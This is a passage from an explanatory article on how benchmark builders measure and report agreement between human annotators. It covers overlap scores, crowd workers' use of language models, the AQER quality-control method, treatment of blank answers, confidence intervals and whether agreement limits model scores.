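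Among the remaining annotators, the average correlation between two people ranged from 0.53 for Russian to 0.73 for Cantonese. Filtering clearly wasn't the only influence, since French reached 0.70 with all ten of its original annotators, while Russian dropped two and still had the lowest correlation. Some of the 20 excluded people may have been careless, and others may have had a consistent but unusual sense of what makes two words similar. The builders used rank correlation in the final step, so it did not penalise people for generally giving high or low scores. Overlap scores don't adjust in a similar way for people who habitually write more or less than others.

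Similar annotators can also share blind spots. If one expert trains them all, they may learn that expert's mistakes. Kummerfeld notes that selecting workers by their performance on a first task may produce a biased sample, which matters most when the task is subjective, as in *IMPACTeen*.

Still, reference answers of similar length and format are easier to use, especially if the benchmark will score systems by exact match or token F1. A builder can get this consistency by asking all annotators to follow a rule such as "answer in no more than four words". The three wordy annotators could then stay, and agreement might still reach 0.80.

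A fixed style also affects how the benchmark scores systems. If all the reference answers are terse, a model that gives correct but wordy answers would score about 0.40, while human annotators would score 0.80 against one another. The model would then appear to perform at half the human level. Systems should therefore receive the same instructions about length as the annotators.

The best way to find out what a qualification test selects for is to compare selected and rejected annotators' answers to the same questions. Judges can mark each answer as correct or incorrect without knowing which group wrote it. If the two groups are equally accurate, the test has mainly selected for style.

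### Annotators who use language models

Agreement is evidence of reliability only if annotators work independently, which two people don't do if they paste the same question into the same language model. Researchers noticed this problem soon after ChatGPT appeared, starting with *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a study of Mechanical Turk workers who summarised texts.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific, a platform for research studies. They asked 168 workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers and gave no instructions about AI. A classifier trained on older human summaries and on summaries by GPT-4 and ChatGPT estimated that about a third of the new summaries were synthetic. Although the classifier had no information about whether workers had copied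 text, it labelled 55% of summaries as synthetic when they had and 9% when they had not.

A second experiment, with 720 workers, measured how similar different people's summaries of the same abstract were. This "homogeneity" was calculated with ROUGE-L, so it is the same kind of figure that a benchmark builder might report as agreement. It was 45.6% among summaries the classifier labelled synthetic and 27.1% among those it labelled human. The classifier may have exaggerated the gap by picking out summaries with typical AI phrasing, but the greater similarity among synthetic summaries is consistent with other research on AI-assisted writing.

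The effect on a whole pool's average depends on how many pairs of annotators both use a model. If a share q of annotators do, and a synthetic summary resembles a human one only as much as two human ones resemble each other, the average is:

27.1% + q² × (45.6% − 27.1%)

The average rises to only 29.2% when a third of annotators use a model, compared with 35.3% when two-thirds do and 45.6% when all do. Modest model use can therefore go unnoticed in the average. It is easier to see in the individual pair scores, because a few pairs of annotators will have unusually similar answers on many items.

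Qualification tests scored on content may make the problem worse by favoring workers who use a model. The synthetic summaries kept 40.1% of the key terms from the abstracts, compared with 31.2% for the human ones, and today's models are much better than those of 2023.

Veselovsky and colleagues found that precautions helped but did not solve the problem:

| Precaution | Estimated use of language models |
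|---|---|
| None | 27.6% |
| Disabling copy and paste | 24.1% |
| Asking workers directly not to use AI | 24.0% |
| Both | 15.8% |

These measures had drawbacks. Among summaries labelled as human, a direct request not to use AI lowered the share of key terms by 6.2%. Disabling copy and paste also removed a useful sign of who had used a model.

Crowd workers still use language models to write free-text answers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. The true figure is probably higher, because researchers with more than five years' experience reported it more often (60%). Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on Prolific admitted to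 using language models for open-ended questions. They conclude that nobody can yet reliably distinguish human answers from AI-assisted ones in this setting.

Fourteen of the 44 researchers listed high similarity between different workers' answers among the signs that had made them suspicious. A benchmark builder might report the same similarity as evidence of good annotation. Careful annotators produce high overlap on short factual answers, so it is no reason for suspicion there. But if two annotators independently write 50-word explanations and most of the words match, the builder should find out why before reporting the score.

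Velutharambath and colleagues consider annotators' use of AI less of a concern for factual questions than in studies of human opinion or behaviour. An AI-assisted answer to a factual question may well be correct, but when annotators use a model, their agreement partly measures how consistently the model answers the same question. That model may also score well on the benchmark just because the reference answers use its phrasing.

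### Checking free text without known answers

Builders can't prepare expert answers for every item, and hidden checks cover only a few. One alternative is to compare each worker's answers with everyone else's. *Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* does this with a method called AQER, for questions that have a single correct answer:

1. Convert every answer into an embedding.
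2. For each question, average the workers' embeddings to estimate what the correct answer looks like.
3. Score each worker by how close their answers are to these averages, using cosine similarity.
4. Recompute the averages, giving more weight to workers with higher scores, and repeat until the weights stop changing.

The idea is that correct answers resemble one another, while wrong answers differ in many directions and cancel out.

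To test it, the researchers had two groups of 40 workers each answer 15 questions about short Wikipedia texts, and two people graded every answer. They also used an existing set of computer science answers, from which they simulated workers. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores for the workers and the workers' average grades, as *Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* reports them:

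| Method | Science and sport | History and film | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1, best match with another worker's answer | 0.747 | 0.594 | 0.842 |
| BLEU, single words | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.787 |
| BERTScore | 0.629 | 0.441 | 0.806 |
| Language-model judge (GPT-4o mini) | 0.890 | 0.808 | 0.890 |
| AQER | 0.945 | 0.906 | 0.883 |

Overlap with other workers' answers somewhat identified the better workers, which supports using it as a low-effort first filter, but it was much less accurate than AQER on the two sets of real workers.

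The language-model judge graded each answer directly, given only the question and the answer. Using a small model from 2024, it came close to AQER, so a current model might well do better. AQER's advantage is that it can work on subjects the judge has no information about.

These methods, like qualification tests, are more accurate with more questions. On the computer science data, AQER's scores had an average correlation with the human grades of 0.79 for ten questions and above 0.9 for 30. A builder who rejects people after ten answers will therefore make more mistakes than one who waits for more answers.

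AQER fails when bad answers resemble one another. In simulations where half the workers were poor, its accuracy dropped sharply once the correlation between the poor workers' answers reached 0.7. In another simulation, AQER performed noticeably worse when more than about 30% of workers shared the same bias. The paper describes this as very unlikely unless workers are deliberately attacking the system. That seems too optimistic now that a third of workers may be using language models, since people who use the same model can easily get the same wrong answer. However, the simulations used random numbers instead of text, so the 30% figure is not a precise limit for real answers.

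Other methods try to improve the final answer or remove obviously bad ones. *Human-LLM Hybrid Text Answer Aggregation for Crowd Annotations* (Li, 2024) studies how people and language models can combine several workers' answers into one, much like consolidation. *Transparent Reference-free Automated Evaluation of Open-Ended User Survey Responses* (An, Ji and colleagues) describes a method that filters out gibberish and then rates the remaining answers on qualities such as effort and relevance. An answer can pass such checks and still be wrong, particularly if a language model wrote it.

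If many workers might share an error, comparing them with one another would miss it. The builder can expose such errors with a small number of questions whose answers an expert has checked, preferably questions that language models tend to get wrong.

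## How pair scores are combined and what the reported figure shows

A benchmark paper usually reports one agreement figure instead of the individual pair scores. The builder combines the pair scores first across the annotators who answered an item, then across items. The same pair scores can produce very different figures, depending on how the builder combines them and treats blank answers.

### Averaging over pairs or keeping the best match

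Suppose three annotators, A, B and C, answer a question. A and B give identical answers, and C's answer has a word-overlap score of 0.4 with each of theirs, so the pair scores are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over pairs | (1.0 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3 | 0.60 |
| Each annotator against the best match among the others | (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.4) / 3 | 0.80 |
| One chosen annotator against the best match | A or B: 1.0; C: 0.4 | 1.0 or 0.4 |

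The mean over pairs estimates how similar two randomly picked annotators' answers are, which is what most people mean by agreement. The best-match score only measures whether each answer resembles at least one other, so it can be perfect even when the annotators are split. For example, if two of four annotators date a treaty to 1912 and the other two date it to 1921, every answer has an identical match and the best-match score is 1. But only two of the six pairs agree, so the mean over pairs is 0.33.

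Builders use the best match because they usually score models that way, so it suits comparisons between people and models.

When the number of annotators varies, the benchmark builder should average the pair scores within each item before averaging across items. An item with five annotators has ten pairs and an item with two has one, so pooling all the pairs gives the first item ten times the weight of the second. If the builder collected extra answers only for disputed items, pooling would understate agreement.

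### What adding annotators does

Suppose each annotator gives the standard answer with a probability of 0.7, and otherwise writes something that has no words in common with anyone else's answer. Two annotators match with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The expected mean over pairs stays at 0.49 however many annotators the builder hires. But an annotator scores 1 on the best-match rule if at least one of k others also gave the standard answer:

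expected best match = 0.7 × (1 − 0.3^k)

This is 0.49 with one other annotator, 0.64 with two and 0.69 with four, although the annotators are no more consistent than before.

*FQuAD* cites this effect when comparing its enlarged version 1.1 with SQuAD 1.1. Human token F1 was 91.2% on both test sets, but exact match was 75.9% for the French questions and 82.3% for the English ones. SQuAD had an average of 4.8 answers per question, and the French benchmark had three. The French answers were also longer (4.24 tokens against 2.72, without articles), which makes exact matches rarer, so the number of answers can explain only part of the gap in exact match.

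### The human scores on SQuAD, FQuAD and MeeQA

Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance on SQuAD's test set by treating the second answer to each question as the human's prediction and scoring it against whichever of the other answers matched it best. This gave an F1 of 86.8% and an exact match score of 77.0%.

Using one annotator per question wastes data and makes the question's score depend on whose answer is second. Over thousands of questions, this dependence should mostly add noise. *FQuAD* avoids it by rotating through all three answers, which always gives 0.80 in the example above.

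Rotation leaves another problem unsolved, which Apel and colleagues point out in their work on meeting questions. If a question has n human answers, a model can match any of them, but an annotator can match only the other n − 1. In the example with a probability of 0.7, a model that answered exactly like an annotator would seem better than the annotators, because it would score 0.68 against three references while each annotator would score 0.64 against two.

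The remedy is to score the model against every set of n − 1 references and average the results. Suppose a model's answer matches one of three references exactly and shares no words with the other two. It would score 1 against all three together. Two of the three pairs of references contain the matching answer, so the corrected score is 0.67.

The correction could matter for *FQuAD*, which reported in 2020 that its best model outscored people 92.2% to 91.2% on F1 and 82.1% to 75.9% on exact match. Its metric takes the best match over all the reference answers, and the model would have three of these to match while each person would have two. The extra reference could easily account for the model's one-point lead on F1.

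Human scores also depend on the mix of questions. In SQuAD's development set, human F1 was 95.4% when the answer was a person and 82.4% when it was a verb phrase. The French annotators matched exactly on 90.5% of "who" questions but only 56.8% of "why" questions. For version 1.1, the builders asked for more complex questions. Human exact match was 74.1% on the new test questions, against 78.4% on the old ones. *FQuAD* treats the lower score as proof that the new questions are harder. They may be, but vaguer questions or longer answers would also lower the score.

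### Items that both annotators left blank

The rule that two blank answers count as perfect agreement has a large effect on the figures from Chu and colleagues, because their benchmark has many blanks. Each abstract has 16 possible aspects, such as funding or adverse events, and few abstracts cover them all. The 20 abstracts that two people annotated give 320 combinations of abstract and aspect, of which 239 had something to summarise. If the second annotator also left the other 81 blank, the average ROUGE-L of 0.67 for the summaries implies a lower average where there was something to write:

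(0.67 × 320 − 81) / 239 ≈ 0.56

The same calculation lowers token F1 for the marked phrases from 0.64 to about 0.52. These are estimates, because the second annotator may not have left exactly the same aspects blank.

Dropping the blanks isn't a full solution, since deciding that an abstract contains no answer is a judgment too. Suppose that of 100 items, both annotators leave 30 blank, only one of them answers 10 (five each), and both answer 60 with an average F1 of 0.70:

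| Treatment of blanks | Result |
|---|---|
| Two blanks count as 1, one blank as 0 | F1 of 0.72 |
| Leave out items that both left blank | F1 of 0.60 |
| Keep only items that both answered | F1 of 0.70 |
| Compare only whether each annotator answered | Kappa of 0.78 |

Reporting the kappa and the F1 together is clearest. The kappa measures how well the annotators agreed on whether there was an answer, and the F1 measures how much their answers overlapped when both gave one.

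Sorting items by whether they have an answer can also raise the human score. Apel and colleagues classed a question as unanswered if at least half of its annotators had marked no answer. When two of three annotators do so, those two match each other and score 1, while the third scores 0. The human score on an unanswered question with three annotators therefore can't be lower than 0.67. People scored 88.6% on the unanswered test questions, partly because of how the researchers selected those questions.

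### How precise the figure is

A benchmark builder can estimate the uncertainty of an average by bootstrapping. A program draws items at random from the sample, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample. It averages their scores, repeats the process thousands of times, and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the averages. The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval. The program should draw whole items instead of single pair scores, because the pairs for one item share answers and so are not independent. If the figure is corrected for chance, the program should recalculate the baseline each time.

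If, for example, scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 across items, the interval is about ±0.13 with 20 items, ±0.05 with 138 and ±0.02 with 864.

When items from the same document resemble one another, as they often do, the program should resample whole documents. For example, the same procedure gave SQuAD a human F1 of 86.8% on the test set and 90.5% on the development set. Each set had roughly 10,000 questions, so an interval from resampling single questions could be no wider than about ±0.7 points, far too narrow to account for the 3.7-point gap. But the development set covered only 48 articles, and Rajpurkar and colleagues gave each worker the questions for a whole article, so one careless worker or confusing article could affect hundreds of questions.

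Resampling items also does not account for the choice of annotators. If only two people annotated the sample, the interval shows how their agreement might vary on other items, but a different pair might agree much more or much less.

### Is agreement a ceiling for models?

Many researchers have treated agreement between annotators as the highest score a model can reach. The reference answers come from people, so it seems a model can't match one person more closely than another person does. In 2015, for example, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen built a new word-similarity benchmark, SimLex-999, partly because models had reached the level of human agreement on the older ones.

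In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) argue that agreement between annotators does not set an upper limit on machine learning performance. They found the claim that it does in research papers, university lectures and textbook slides. They build on work by Boguslav and Cohen (2017), who found no published evidence for the claim and 20 systems that contradicted it.

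A model's score can exceed the agreement between annotators. Suppose two annotators each answer 90% of questions correctly, make their errors independently and never give the same wrong answer. They agree on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions, but a model that is always right agrees with either of them on 90%. Errors in the references therefore limit the model's score to 90%, not 81%. If the references come from a majority vote of three such annotators, this limit rises to about 97%.

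Richie and colleagues made the same point with simulations. Two simulated annotators gave yes-or-no labels, and the chance of a "yes" depended on a single number for each item. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 labels, half from each annotator, and tested it on 100 items that both had labelled. Over 100 runs, the annotators' average F1 with each other was 0.58, while the model's average F1 with them was 0.67. The model scored higher because it always chose the more likely label, while the annotators sometimes did not.

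The researchers then varied how noisy the annotators were, how far their standards differed, how much relevant information the model lacked, and whether the model's own choices were noisy. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. The eight exceptions all involved a model that lacked information the annotators used, and in seven of them the model's choices were also noisy. The count depends on which settings the researchers chose, so it does not show how often a model beats annotators' agreement with real data.

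The model's lead grew as the annotators' standards diverged, because it learned a compromise between them. Token F1 also favors compromise. Suppose one annotator writes a two-word answer and the other writes an eight-word answer that contains it. Their F1 is 0.40. A four-word answer that contains the shorter one and is contained in the longer one scores 0.67 against each. All three answers may be equally correct, so a score above human agreement doesn't show that a model is better than people.

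In MeeQA, Apel and colleagues corrected the overlap scores for the number of references, and all the language models they trained still scored higher than people. On test questions with an answer, people had an F1 of 64.3% and the models had between 74.1% and 75.9%. But people were better at recognising that a question had no answer.

The ceiling view is partly right. In the first set of simulations, agreement and model performance had a correlation of 0.48 across runs, so low agreement is a reason to expect low scores. Agreement can also exceed the score of a perfect model if annotators share mistakes. If both annotators copy the same wrong answer from a misleading source on 15% of questions and answer the rest correctly, they agree on every question, but a model that is always right scores 85%.

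Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, raise a different objection to human baselines. At the time, the best systems beat the human exact-match scores by 8.3 points on SQuAD 1.1 and 4.1 points on SQuAD 2.0. Tedeschi and colleagues argue that the human score on version 1.1 was probably too low because it compared one arbitrary annotator's answers with the others'. The human score on version 2.0 instead used a majority vote among several annotators.

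They found further inconsistencies in SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language-understanding tasks. Where pay was known, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and people usually answered only a small sample of the questions the systems answered. On BoolQ, SuperGLUE's yes-or-no task, people scored 89.0% on 100 questions, about 3% of the test set. The 95% interval for that score is roughly 81% to 94%, which includes the scores of all five leading systems they compared (90.5% to 92.4%).

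SQuAD's human score has similar limits. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid $9 an hour and recommended a speed of five questions in two minutes. The score measures how consistently people answered at that speed, and a careful reader with more time might have done considerably better. Together, I think these objections show that both models and people can do better than the agreement score. When a model does, someone has to read the answers to find out why.

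### How recent benchmarks report agreement

Two recent benchmarks each used several measures:

| Benchmark | Task | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | Choosing sentences | 2 | Kappa 0.80 |
| MAPLE | Writing summaries | 2 | ROUGE-L 0.67 |
| MAPLE | Marking phrases | 2 | Token F1 0.64 |
| FilBench | Multiple choice | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.82 |
| FilBench | Translating | 3 | ROUGE-L 0.76 |

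FilBench tests language models in Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano. In *FILBENCH*, Miranda, Aco and colleagues (2025) checked the benchmark by having three of the paper's authors, all native Filipino speakers, answer 150 of its items. For translations, they averaged ROUGE-L over the pairs of annotators. They also compared the annotators' answers with the stored ones. Kappa was 0.88 for the annotators' majority choice, and ROUGE-L averaged 0.78 for their individual translations.

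The table does not show that FilBench's translators agreed better than MAPLE's summary writers. A translator has to convey everything in a sentence, while a summary writer also decides what to include. The blank answers in MAPLE raise its average, and FilBench's figure comes from a different number of people on a different kind of text. Comparing rows within a benchmark is no safer, because the score depends on the metric. For the same MAPLE summaries, BERTScore was 0.72, five points higher than ROUGE-L.

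MAPLE's averages also combine aspects of very different difficulty. Kappa for choosing sentences was at least 0.93 for blinding, funding and registration, but 0.44 for the comparison treatment. Chu and colleagues attribute the low value to trials of combined treatments, where it is not always clear which treatment is being tested and which is the comparison. Each aspect has equal weight, so adding another easy one, such as the journal's name, would raise the average.

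Chance overlap probably varies between aspects as well. The example summary for blinding, "The study was double-blind", could describe many other trials, so two people's summaries of different abstracts would often match perfectly. For an aspect with so few possible answers, kappa on the answer itself would be more informative than ROUGE-L.

Both benchmarks cite Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which labels kappa values up to 0.20 as slight agreement, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate, up to 0.80 as substantial, and higher values as almost perfect. Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary. MAPLE's 0.80 and FilBench's 0.82 fall on either side of the boundary between substantial and almost perfect, but with only 20 abstracts and 150 items, a gap of 0.02 is well within the uncertainty.

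The Landis-Koch scale does not apply to ROUGE-L or token F1, because zero on those scores does not mean chance agreement. Correcting a ROUGE-L of 0.67 for chance gives 0.63 with a cross-item baseline of 0.10, but 0.49 with a baseline of 0.35. On the scale, these corrected scores would be "substantial" and "moderate" respectively. Correcting for chance does not fully justify the labels either, since the corrected score still depends on the distance function, a problem the alpha cut-offs share. Miranda and colleagues apply the scale only to kappa, but call their ROUGE-L scores "also high" without a baseline for comparison.

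A comparison with the stored answers can serve as a target for models, with the reservations above. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2025 results, scored about 0.46 on FilBench's translation category, compared with 0.78 for the annotators on their sample. The gap reflects more than translation skill, because ROUGE-L penalises overlong answers even if the translation is right. Of the 100 GPT-4o failures the researchers read, 47 were mainly cases of writing too much.

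MAPLE also reports a second check, in which two reviewers who had not annotated the data rated the annotations of 50 abstracts for completeness and conciseness. The average ratings were all above 4.6 out of 5, and the reviewers gave identical ratings 92.1% of the time. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because people who give mostly fives will often match by chance. The ratings are still useful because they measure whether the annotations were good, which the overlap scores do not. They also cover more of the data, since 132 of the 152 abstracts had only one annotator and so could not be given overlap scores.

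### Low overlap as a sign of bad questions

An average can hide a few questions that nobody could answer properly. Individual pair scores can help to find them. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, provide an unusually clear test, because they had people answer nonsense questions. (They had created the questions to copy a question-answering model by recording its responses.)

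To make a question, they drew random words from a paragraph, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. Some of the paragraphs were real text from Wikipedia and others were random words too. They also sorted the questions by whether five models trained on SQuAD all gave the same answer or had no overlap with one another. Three graduate students answered each set of 20 questions, with different students for each set:

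| Paragraph and question | Models' answers | Mean token F1 over pairs of students | Questions on which no two students shared a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD | – | 93.3% | 0 of 20 |
| Real paragraph, nonsense question | Identical | 45.3% | 6 of 20 |
| Nonsense paragraph and question | Identical | 29.9% | 7 of 20 |
| Real paragraph, nonsense question | No overlap | 25.5% | 7 of 20 |
| Nonsense paragraph and question | No overlap | 11.7% | 15 of 20 |

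Agreement was far lower on the nonsense questions than on the real ones. On 35 of the 80 nonsense questions, no two students' answers shared a word, which never happened on a real question. A benchmark builder who checked only the questions with no overlap would have found those 35 and missed the other 45. When Krishna and colleagues interviewed the students, they learned that many had looked in the paragraph for words from the question and picked a nearby name. Students who guess the same way will sometimes agree on a question that has no answer, which is how one set of nonsense questions reached an F1 of 45.3%.

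The method works best for marked answers, because written answers with the same meaning can easily score zero if they use different words. Real benchmarks also contain subtler faults than random words, and annotators may agree on a faulty question more often than they did here.

On the real questions, the students' F1 was 93.3% with one another but only 85.1% with SQuAD's stored answers. The set is so small that two questions where all three students gave an answer unlike the stored one could account for the whole difference. A builder should read such questions first, because the annotators may all have misread the question or the stored answer may be wrong.

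Twenty questions are enough to separate sense from nonsense but too few to measure agreement precisely. All three students gave the same answer to 15 of the real questions, and exactly two agreed on another three, so 80% of the pairs of answers matched exactly. Resampling the 20 questions gives a 95% interval of about 63% to 95%.

### What a benchmark builder should report

Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 dataset papers, of which 314 reported human annotation or validation. They judged that most of these managed quality well, but rated 30% as below standard. Samples tended to be too small for sound conclusions about agreement or error rates, and many papers gave an agreement figure without interpreting it. Papers often left out who the annotators were and how the work was organised, and few mentioned training or a pilot study.

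Tedeschi and colleagues recommend that builders describe the annotators, their pay, training and guidelines, state how they calculated the human score, and release every individual annotation. Releasing the annotations is probably the most useful of these, because readers can then apply a different formula or combination rule themselves. For an overlap score, the problems described so far suggest this minimum:

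- **Formula:** the exact score, the normalisation and the way the program split the text into tokens.
- **Combination:** whether the figure is a mean over pairs or a best match, and whether the builder averaged within items first.
- **Sample:** how many items and documents had more than one annotator, how the builder chose them, and how many people answered each.
- **Blanks:** how many items both annotators left blank, how many only one did, and how these affected the average.
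- **Chance:** the cross-item baseline, and whether it comes from the same document or from different ones.
- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval, with the unit that the builder resampled.
- **Length:** typical answer lengths, with separate scores for short and long answers if they vary a lot.
- **Annotators:** how the builder selected and trained them, and whether the score is from before or after consolidation.
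- **Low scores:** what someone found on reading the pairs with the least overlap.

Most of this fits into a few sentences, as in this invented example: "Two trained annotators independently answered 300 questions from 60 randomly chosen documents. Both left the same 24 questions blank, and only one answered another 9. On the other 267, mean token F1 was 0.71 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.76, from resampling documents), compared with 0.14 for answers to different questions about the same document. We read the 40 pairs with the lowest scores: 26 were paraphrases, 9 contained annotator errors and 5 came from ambiguous questions, which we removed."
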